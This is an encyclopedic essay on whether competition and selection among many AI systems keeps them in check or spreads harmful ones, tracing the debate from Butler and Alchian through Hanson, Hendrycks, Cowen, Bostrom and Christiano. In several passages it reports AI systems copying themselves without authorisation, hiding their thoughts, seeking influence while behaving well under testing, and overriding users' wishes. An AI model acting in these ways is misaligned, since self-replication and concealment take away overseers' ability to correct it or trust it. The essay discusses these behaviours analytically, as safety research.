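# Natural selection among competing AI systems: safeguard or danger?

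## Background: one dominant AI, many competing AIs, and what selection means

Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many powerful AI systems to expect, and about whether having many would make people safer. Some fear a single system that outgrows every rival. Some economists instead predicted many systems with many owners, and trusted competition, customers and courts to keep them in order. From 2023, a number of AI safety researchers accepted that forecast but argued that competition among AIs works like natural selection and will tend to spread the kinds of AI that harm people.

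### One AI or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the single-winner outcome a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other power could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom saw some attractions in the idea, since a singleton could stop arms races. The risk is that a badly run singleton would have no competitors, whereas a badly run state in a divided world loses people and ground to its neighbours.

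The AI version of the fear is called "foom" and owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length and remained unpersuaded, set out the steps in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a large improvement in the design of its AI. The improved system helps the team quickly find further improvements, while everyone else's systems improve much less. Within hours or months, the AI outperforms the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and effectively takes over. Law, competition and politics can do little to restrain it, so people's safety depends on whether the team got the design right at the start.

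Hanson replies that this story ignores how competition spreads power and shapes behaviour. This is the best-known form of what one may call the economist critique. Innovation has rarely come in such large jumps, and Hanson sees no sign that machine learning is an exception. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson expects a multipolar future, with many AI systems and owners, none of them dominant. Rival suppliers sell systems of similar ability at similar prices, and the systems improve gradually. If the AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stops sending them where passengers are waiting, the firm notices and replaces it. A passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) sums up the forecast as "lawful capitalism".

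Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety agrees with Hanson about the number of AIs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he finds it more reasonable to expect many useful systems, which multiply and gain competence task by task, than one system that goes overnight from incompetence to mastering everything. Yet in the happier of his two fictional stories about the future, a single well-meaning laboratory dominates the market and gives its own good intentions to most of the world's AIs. In the unhappy story, competing companies and governments adopt whichever AIs serve them best against their rivals, and the AIs that spread turn out to be deceptive and hungry for power. Hanson also expects many competing AIs, but his account has almost nothing else in common with this second story.

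### Natural selection outside biology

Natural selection is change in a population caused by variants with different heritable traits spreading at different rates. The usual test is whether the population meets three conditions named by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires genes or even living things. Individuals must differ (variation). Later individuals must tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention). Different variants must survive and multiply at different rates (differential fitness).

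Hendrycks uses web browsers as an illustration. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator did little more than show static pages. Later ones differed in whether they offered tabs, video, pop-up blockers or extensions, which supplied the variation. Programmers built each version from the previous one, and companies copied what worked for their rivals, so many features carried over from one year's browsers to the next. This is retention, which requires only that successive versions resemble each other, not that browsers reproduce. Users then downloaded some browsers far more than others. Google's Chrome spread, while Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and replaced it with Microsoft Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The population of browsers changed by selection even though engineers deliberately designed each one.

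Philosophers disagree about how much the three conditions settle. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes Lewontin's 1985 statement that they are "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists counterexamples to both claims. A population can meet all three conditions and stay as it is, because selection holds several variants in balance. It can also evolve when its variants leave equal numbers of offspring, if one of them breeds twice as fast. This is a good reason to define fitness as a rate of spread, particularly for software, where the time between generations can be very short. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that the conditions give only a minimal definition, which a process can satisfy while differing a great deal from evolution in the wild. The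 more that foresight and deliberate design steer the process, the less Darwinian they judge it to be. It is therefore fairly easy to show that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but this shows only that some selection will occur, not what it will favour.

### Why "fit" does not mean "good"

In evolutionary theory, a variant's fitness is the rate at which it spreads, regardless of its worth to anyone. In ordinary speech, "fit" means healthy, so "survival of the fittest" sounds like praise for the survivors. Microsoft for a time required Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, which helped the browser spread without making it any better to use. Hendrycks makes the same point about AI products, which may sell because they are useful to their buyers or because they only appear to be.

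*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) measures the gap in simulated markets of twenty AI agents. All the agents ran on the same large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent faced the same long arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer at all. Agents began with 1,000 units and left the market if their balance fell below zero. Each one that left was replaced by a newcomer with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

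The researchers ran two versions of this market, ten times each. One version fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. The other ignored mistakes and charged one unit for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that an agent wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote more got more sums right but were charged more. An agent that used the opening average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Terse agents lasted longer and left more copies of their prompts, but were nearly always wrong. None of the agents knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so they can't have been deliberately exploiting the rule. Careless copying doesn't explain the result either. When the team removed agents at random and rewarded nothing, accuracy rose from 38% to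 67%, though with only ten runs that rise may be chance.

The second market is somewhat exaggerated, since a customer who can check a sum will not keep paying for wrong answers. An economist could fairly say that the 94% figure is more realistic. But agents competed to survive in both markets, and the same model gave nearly perfect answers in one and nearly useless ones in the other because the payment rules differed. An economist who expects competition to produce good results is therefore assuming something about what buyers can see and what they pay for, and so is a pessimist who expects bad results.

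### Four levels at which selection acts

Biologists have found genes that spread through a population even though they do not help the animals carrying them reproduce. Whether such a gene counts as fit depends on whether one counts copies of the gene or the animals' offspring. For AI, one could count at least four things: behaviours during training, products on the market, the firms and states that use those products, and software agents that might copy themselves.

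Selection happens first in training, when a developer's software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Habits that earn a high score stay in the finished model and others fade, so the score acts as their fitness. People write the scoring rules, but the rules do not always reward what people intended. Hendrycks observes that if raters reward the answers they believe to be true, they also reward a model for telling them what they already think. Much research on the motives AIs might acquire is about this level of selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, for example, describes a hypothetical model that wants above all to have influence once it is in use and would give up reward in training to get it, so a high training score and wide later use are different goals for that model.

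At the product level, buyers select. They compare models, keep some and drop others, and developers copy whatever sells. Economists' arguments are usually about this level. The taxi firm that drops its scheduler is selecting among products, and so are the users who abandoned Internet Explorer. Hanson's view of AI values also concerns this level. He argues that an AI's makers and customers roughly choose the values implicit in what it does, and that they have good reason to test for mistakes because they are mostly the ones harmed.

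Selection also acts on the firms and states that own AIs. They grow or shrink partly according to how they use AI, so what spreads is a way of running an organisation, with the AI as one part of it. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions over to AIs to lose out to those that agree. The closest historical parallel is how farming displaced hunting and gathering, which Guive Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they replaced. Probably few people would have chosen this change for humanity, but nobody was in a position to choose. Hanson, by contrast, sees rivalry among owners as a protection, because armies hold each other in check and an employee mistreated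 by one employer can go to another.

The remaining possibility, which is no longer wholly hypothetical, is that AI agents copy themselves without any person deciding that they should. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They add that this ability did not evolve, but that it could make evolution outside human control possible. Biologically minded critics of AI usually have this possibility in mind, as does Hendrycks in the later stages of the unhappy story, where AIs build and modify their own successors. Boudry and Friederich reject much of Hendrycks's argument but agree that AIs which reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. They disagree with him about whether AI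 development today, in which people decide what to copy, is more like that case or more like dog breeding.

Many disagreements in this literature come from applying arguments about one level of selection to another. The taxi scheduler is easy to discipline as a product, because stranded passengers complain and the firm loses money. But suppose it serves the firm well by breaking labour or traffic law undetected. The firm has no wish to replace it, and competitors whose schedulers obey the law lose trade. Buyers' freedom to switch does not help here, since the buyer is content and the harm falls on other people. And if the scheduler could copy itself onto other machines, the firm could not get rid of it just by ceasing to use it. Pessimists can make the same mistake in the other direction. Evidence that firms are in a hurry to automate is about selection among firms, and does not show that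 any AI is spreading itself or will acquire a drive to survive. Boudry and Friederich make a related criticism of Hendrycks, that he conflates a minimal sense of "natural selection" with a much stronger one.

By late 2026, safety researchers were no longer the only ones describing competition among AIs in Darwinian terms. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two finance scholars at the MIT Sloan School of Management, presents a mathematical model in which families of AI systems compete to reproduce. Selection in the model can favour AIs that benefit people, but only while people are good at directing their support to the right systems and the systems still need that support. People who accept the Darwinian description can still disagree about values and predictions. Hanson, for example, doubts that it is even worth trying to keep all future generations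 under the control of the present one, and no forecast could settle that disagreement over values. But if both sides expect competition among many AIs, evidence can help show who was right about its effects.

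## Competition as a safeguard: the economists' argument

Economists who trust competition to keep AI in order rely on five premises, though none of them sets these out as a list:

1. There will be many AIs with many owners, and none of them will dominate.
2. People choose which AIs spread, so AIs come to please people.
3. Contracts, property and law bind AIs as they bind firms.
4. Change is gradual enough for people to correct mistakes.
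5. The outcome is acceptable.

Customers who dislike one AI can switch only if there are others, and developers will mind losing them only if customers decide which AIs spread. Some harms fall on people who neither bought nor sold the AI, and for those harms the argument depends on courts and liability. All of this takes time, because firms have to notice a failure and legislators have to respond to it. If premises 1 to 4 hold, they support the prediction that AIs will mostly do what their owners and customers pay for, within the law. Premise 5 is a value judgement, so someone could accept the prediction and still reject the premise.

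### Alchian and Friedman on the survival of firms

Economists used natural selection to defend their own theories long before anyone applied it to AI. Textbooks around 1950 assumed that firms maximise profit, but managers tended to tell researchers they used rules of thumb. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further and argued that "maximise profit" could not guide a decision when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results. If one plan has a higher average return than another but also a wider spread, neither is the "maximum", and a manager can only prefer one range to the other.

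Alchian's solution was to look at which firms survive, not at what they intended. Firms stay in business if they make profits, whether through good planning or luck, and disappear if they make losses. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't know. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing course. In the same way, higher wages will shift an industry towards firms that use less labour, even if every manager says wages don't affect hiring, because firms that use more labour now have higher costs and fail more often. Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection,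 which is close to the three conditions Lewontin set out twenty years later.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used the same idea to defend profit maximisation as an assumption for making predictions. Expert billiard players shoot as if they could solve the equations of motion, and they would not be experts if they couldn't somehow reach the same result. Firms likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products. A firm may decide by habit or chance, but it gains resources when its decisions happen to match the profit-maximising ones and loses resources when they don't. Friedman gave more weight, however, to the theory's long record of predictions that nobody had managed to contradict.

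Neither author promised that competition brings out the best. In Alchian's account, a firm only has to beat its actual rivals to survive, as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Luck can also keep a firm going for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players draw level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs carried on, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management. Alchian also didn't expect trial and error to lead firms to the best way of doing things. A firm is like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach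 the top of the mound. And when conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last move helped or hurt.

Friedman himself had reservations. He thought that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would predict the effect of a cigarette tax, but not how they behaved under wartime price controls, when they raised output at a capped price to protect their brands. He also complained that because economics is important to public policy, people confuse scientific analysis with judgements about what is good.

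Under this older theory, someone who knows what an AI system needs to stay in use can predict which kinds will spread, whatever their developers intend, but not whether those kinds are worth having. Alchian's point about changing conditions also raises a problem for premise 4, because a customer who compares this year's AI with last year's learns little if the work, the prices and the rival products have all changed.

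### Hanson's case against a single winner

Hanson made much of his case for premise 1 in blog posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and then described the closest real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it especially productive, even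 at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation is that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when rivals can copy one another's work, share technical standards, or buy from one another, since the winner's suppliers then share in its gains. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Premise 1 is therefore an empirical claim about copying, standards and trade among AI developers,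 and it would become less secure if they learned to keep their methods secret.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added a condition, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. If a technology advances in sudden jumps, he argued, whoever makes one first can stop trading with the others. An AI that values trade at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000 will choose the takeover. Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but he asked why AI should advance in such jumps when other technologies mostly haven't. He also warned that the expectation of total war is self-fulfilling, because it leads each side to arm itself. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson on speed but agreed with Yudkowsky that an unfriendly AI might hide its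 real thoughts from its programmers until it was nearly certain of victory. One can therefore accept premise 1 without believing that AIs will be honest.

For premise 4, Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that progress often comes in jumps within a narrow field but is smoother across a wide one. "Mental tasks" is a wider field than energy or transport, so an insight that improved all mental tasks at once would be a larger jump than any in those fields. He expects people to deal with most problems as they appear, because controlling a system has usually required detailed knowledge of how it works. Hanson puts the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario below 1%, according to the notes to his podcast with Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*.

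But in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes the likely course of change as gradual "albeit rapid". He writes that an economy dominated by AIs might grow so fast that people now alive would see changes that once took thousands of years. Such growth would not require any single firm to leap ahead of the others, so premise 1 could still hold, but courts and voters would have very little time to correct anything. The historical evidence against sudden jumps therefore supports premise 1 much better than it supports premise 4.

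### Law in place of shared values

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagreed with the many AI safety researchers who think the main task is to give AIs the right values. He argued that people who had to leave their country would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they needed and live without fear of theft or violence, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Likewise, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding. Hanson compared living with robots that far surpass people to retiring in another country. Retired immigrants have no skills to sell and live on their savings, so they need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thinks robots could do this if the same law keeps the peace among robots and between robots and people. Presumably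 robots would then be reluctant to rob people, since doing so would weaken the rules that protect them from each other.

He developed the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson answered that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between strangers with different values. The strangers only need to know what to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's languages. Shared values can even make things worse, because people who all want a house with a sea view will bid against each other for it. He advised having people and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances of interest include both, and use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as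 possible.

Hanson doesn't assume that AIs would obey the law out of goodness. In the Quillette essay, he writes that economists think people obey it mainly because of the threat of punishment and disapproval, and the fear that one violent seizure of property will make the next one easier. Working adults could try to kill the retired and take their savings, but whoever joined in might be a target next time. This comparison only partly supports his argument, because workers also expect to grow old, and many have parents who are already old. AIs have neither of these reasons to spare people, so only punishment and fear of what other AIs might do later would hold them back.

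Hanson calls it a coup when an AI stops obeying the owners of a firm or the government that commands an army, and he thinks the usual defences against coups are mostly sufficient. The owners lose most from a coup, so they have good reason to guard against one. Where a coup could hurt outsiders more than owners, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so he has also suggested charging AI owners for near misses, with higher charges for closer ones. Some lawyers now take a related view. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, advances a "law-first approach" to fitting AI behaviour to human aims and values. Hanson's position depends on somebody still being able to enforce the law against AIs much more capable than people, which is disputed.

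### Cowen's reply to Hendrycks

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He called Hendrycks a serious person but could not understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen thought that a string of verbal arguments could not support such a figure. Because evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, he asked Hendrycks to build one and named two simple assumptions it should include.

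One of Cowen's arguments is that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please people. Users were already choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, and the image generator Midjourney was popular for the same reason. Cowen admitted that the longer-term effect was unclear, since some users might want a ruthless AI. He does not look for ruthlessness when he hires employees or research assistants, but he allowed that it depends on the context, and wondered whether finance bots would be the ones to end the world. He suggested that the system as a whole might be tolerably decentralised and cooperative. He considered whether it would be to be the main question, and thought Hendrycks had hardly addressed it.

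The other assumption is that people can make contracts with AIs as they do with employees. Economists study such contracts as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent whose effort the principal can't fully observe. In a standard textbook version, the agent chooses an effort *e*, which costs it *e*²/2, and produces output equal to *e* plus a random amount with variance σ². The principal sees only the output, and pays a fixed sum plus a share *b* of it. The agent's best choice is *e* = *b*. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the ideal contract sets *b* = 1. The agent keeps everything it produces, pays the principal a fixed fee, and works as hard as it would if the principal could watch. If the agent dislikes risk to a degree *r*, the best share falls to 1/(1 + *r*σ²), because the agent wants some protection from bad luck. When *r*σ² is 1, it does half the ideal amount of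 work. Cowen claimed that risk-neutral AIs might give people the ideal result, and that risk-averse ones would shirk but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection by users would replace the contract.

Cowen found little in Hendrycks's paper about how people would choose AIs when many people are choosing at once. He said its discussion of incentives relied mostly on two odd stories, one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them, and the other about the Indian cobra bounty, which he thought was probably false. He also asked what standard a model should meet before a well-known figure announces a probability of doom as high as Hendrycks's.

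The request for a model was reasonable, though Cowen didn't supply one either, and asked readers for references to any that used his assumptions. Lo and Zhao's model of competing AI families is a later example of the kind of work he wanted. His assumption about pleasing users seems clearly right for 2023, but he limited it to "a while", as he did the one about contracts. The two assumptions therefore don't settle Hendrycks's most alarming predictions, which are about later stages, when AIs build their successors and people understand less of what is going on.

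### How far the theory of contracts reaches

The textbook model assumes that somebody enforces the contract and that the agent wants the payment. It also leaves out theft and sabotage, because the worst the agent can do in the model is nothing.

Hanson nevertheless relies heavily on this theory. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he described AI risk as essentially continuous with existing principal-agent problems. In economics, an "agency rent" is what an agent can extract because its principal can't see everything. Hanson accepts that AIs would collect such rents, but says the literature gives no reason to think the rents grow as the agent becomes more intelligent than the principal. His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off on average with cleverer advisers to choose from.

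Commenters on Overcoming Bias raised two good objections to this. One was that the standard models assume a rational principal, who never does worse by hiring an agent than by managing alone. Economists who use these models can't discover that clever agents make their employers worse off, because the assumption rules it out. The other was that the child is worse off if the king next door also gets cleverer advisers. Neither ruler can then risk overruling advice they don't understand, so both give up more and more control. Here rivalry, which premise 1 treats as protecting people, leads them to hand over power. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off as the pool of agents improves. Cowen made much the same request of Hendrycks.

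Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, tested Hanson's use of principal-agent theory and concluded that the theory does not transfer easily to AI. Its models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. This weakens Hanson's reassurance but does not show that more intelligent agents are more dangerous. The experimental evidence is thin. Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that both sometimes overrode the wishes of the person they were working for. They suggested that this happens because the AI has already been trained by its developer, whose aims may differ from the customer's. This complicates premise 2, but a shopping task with two early models is weak evidence about much more capable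 agents.

### Domingos on useful tools, Brin on rival police

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has a version of premise 2 that doesn't need a market. He writes in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that the computer is "your tool, not your adversary", and he gives his reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, 2018). He argues that people set the goals of learning algorithms, and the algorithms automatically discard any solution that makes no progress towards those goals, so unhelpful solutions die out before a product reaches anyone. People can then check that the result does what they wanted and keeps to any constraints, such as "obey the rules of the road". He thinks AIs are no more likely to turn on people than your hand is to slap you, because they have no will of their own.

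In the same article, Domingos gives a warning that poses a difficulty for this view. He says that AIs take instructions too literally, and advises readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. A car that drove through red lights would be making good progress towards that goal, so the automatic discarding would not remove it, and only the human check could. Collins (2017), in a review of *The Master Algorithm*, admired its explanations of machine learning but thought its opening and close verged on "techno-Panglossianism".

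Domingos expects that "AI police" will be needed to catch criminals who use AI. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, also wants AIs to police each other. He thinks people have mostly restrained the powerful by setting them against one another, much as someone facing a clever lawyer hires another. If AIs are separate, identifiable rivals that gain by exposing each other's misdeeds, people might get protection from systems they could not supervise themselves. Hanson makes a milder version of the point in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, noting that smart AIs will have AI competitors and that people will have AI advisers.

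Brin's proposal fails if the AIs do better by colluding than by informing on each other, however many there are. Yudkowsky has claimed that highly capable AIs would naturally coordinate and merge into a single system, which would defeat any checks based on competition. Hanson finds this claim quite implausible. If Yudkowsky is right, a world could satisfy premise 1 for years and then stop satisfying it, even if no AI had outgrown the rest.

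### In what sense Hanson is an optimist

Of these writers, only Hanson clearly holds all five premises. In his post, Cowen defends premises 2 and 3 for the early period, treats decentralisation as a hopeful possibility, and takes no position on premises 4 and 5. Domingos holds premises 2 and 5, and comes close to premise 4 by predicting that AI progress will level off. He is confident that no AI will seize power because he thinks AIs lack a will, so he hardly needs premise 1. Brin treats premise 1 as something people must bring about, and wants AIs to do much of the enforcing that premise 3 requires. Alchian and Friedman were writing about firms and hold none of the five.

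Hanson accepts premise 5 but, unusually, does not expect people to stay in charge. In the Quillette essay he divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. If all three groups save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, the first two will grow richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. If the change came suddenly, most people would lose the ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most of them might starve. He thinks this is likely enough to plan for. He proposes insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs, funded by a worldwide portfolio of the assets that would gain value if that happened. He prefers this to a basic income paid for by local taxes, because the AI economy might be concentrated in a few places.

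A slower change might leave people comfortable but no longer running their civilisation. AIs may save more patiently or work more productively than people, and those closest to important decisions could collect agency rents. Hanson notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position under the rules that now apply to people. He disagrees, partly because he regards AIs as humanity's descendants. In the 2009 post he hoped that people's "retirement income" would buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in a world that robots had made. He accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize everything and kill most people, but he thinks such revolutions are possible with or without AI.

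The retirement comparison works only for people who have something to retire on. Property law protects savings, but it doesn't help people who have only their labor once nobody will pay for it. Hanson answers that modest savings today, with high interest rates and secure property rights, could support many descendants, and that insurance could cover the rest. People would have to arrange both before they needed them.

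Yudkowsky rejected premise 5 in 2008, for reasons that had little to do with a sudden takeover. In the debate with Hanson, he called a future without any central authority "obviously abhorrent". He argued that rival powers would waste huge resources on defence and race to strip the universe of whatever they could use, until most surviving agents did little but seize resources and copy themselves. He took much of this from Hanson's own papers on where unrestrained competition in space could lead.

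## Futures nobody chose: earlier warnings, and whether competition erodes values

Hanson published the first of those papers in 1998, but the worry behind them was much older. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter described machinery as a new kingdom of life that had evolved from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. Butler suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and that small watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.

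Butler expected people to keep improving machines because it was in their interest, and to end up as the inferior race, in the position that dogs and horses hold under people. He thought the machines would treat people well while they needed people to feed, repair and build them, but he saw that this need would end once machines could reproduce by themselves. He demanded the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could not manage this, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but it assumes, as Cowen did 160 years later, that people keep the machines that serve them best. Cowen inferred that AIs would evolve to please people, and Butler that people would become unable to do without machines. Both can be right, since people may come to depend on the machines that please them.

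### A frontier without property rights

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how a civilisation would behave as it spread from star to star. Astronomers had mostly answered this by intuition, and some expected selection to have good results. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations which gave up material growth would survive, and that the galaxy would therefore fill with "highly ethical and spiritual" ones. Hanson instead used an economic model, in which a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. Colonists want different things, and no authority controls them. No one can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

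Suppose a colony has resources *R* for making seeds, each seed takes *C* to make, and one in *A* seeds survives the journey. On average the colony then founds *G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*) new colonies. If *G* were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther, lose more seeds, and still have enough survivors to pull ahead. Their descendants would then form the front. This continues until the front moves as fast as it can with *G* equal to 1. At that point, only one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony, on average. Toughness matters so much in this race that a million seeds can be as effective as a trillion seeds half as tough.

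The first colonists' wishes hardly matter in this model. Those who prefer to stay and build something lasting are not at the front, and neither are their descendants. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was trying to predict what astronomers should see, not to give a moral warning, but his model shows how shared resources can be destroyed without anyone intending it, as long as colonists vary and the fastest ones keep what they reach. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the colonists' character depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Without coordination, selection determines their character, as it does among competing animals.

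This can be reconciled with Hanson's optimism about AI. The frontier has no courts and nobody owns the empty oases, whereas premise 3 of the economists' argument is that law binds AIs as it binds firms. An economist can consistently trust competition under law and expect the worst from competition for things that nobody owns. Much then depends on how closely an economy run by AIs would resemble the frontier.

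### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) moved the problem from the frontier to the economy at home. He argued against the "Panglossian" belief that evolution will keep improving things because it has produced minds, knowledge and comfort so far. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the others. Our own good record is therefore weak evidence of what evolution usually does.

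One of Bostrom's two scenarios begins with "uploads", human minds scanned and run on computers. Uploads compete for work, and can rent specialised modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their deciding. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. In the end there may be no human-like minds left, only arrangements of modules that are cleverer than anything alive today and possibly not conscious. Such a society would be very rich, but if the modules were not conscious, nobody would enjoy the wealth. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because play, art and friendship no longer help them compete.

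Evolution produced hobbies, but Bostrom argues that they could stop being an advantage, because people today are out of balance with selection. Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, and hardly anyone does. Population has therefore grown more slowly than the economy, and incomes have risen. But an upload could copy itself at once, and a population of uploads might double within days. Even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light could not find new resources that quickly, so income per head would fall towards subsistence and leave nothing for hobbies. Some hobbies might survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom isn't hopeful about this, since more direct evidence can replace display, as when lenders trust bank statements more than Rolex watches.

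Bostrom doubts it would be enough for people who value conscious life to pay for it out of their own earnings, as an economist might suggest. More productive rivals might rob them or lobby for laws against them. Their values, or their children's, might change. And since everyone who wants conscious beings to survive benefits when they do, each person is tempted to leave the expense to others. Even people who kept all their property would own a shrinking fraction of the world, because more efficient rivals would get to the unclaimed resources first. Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that these things won't happen. He proposed a singleton as the remedy.

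### Failure without a villain

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the idea popular among people who worry about AI, although few of its examples involve AI. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they care about. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. If they all run filters at $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch off theirs, so the farmers are heading towards a polluted lake that none of them wants. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, corporate life and the spread of farming, and this breadth was the essay's main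 contribution.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to machine learning. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two failures that differ from the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. The first is a slow decline, in which machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force trying to reduce crime may only reduce reported crime. The second arises from training, which Christiano compares to competitive economies and natural ecosystems because all three can produce patterns that seek to expand their own influence. An AI that seeks influence has reason to behave well as long as good behaviour keeps it in use, so tests may not expose it. Many such systems might then fail together in a sudden breakdown.

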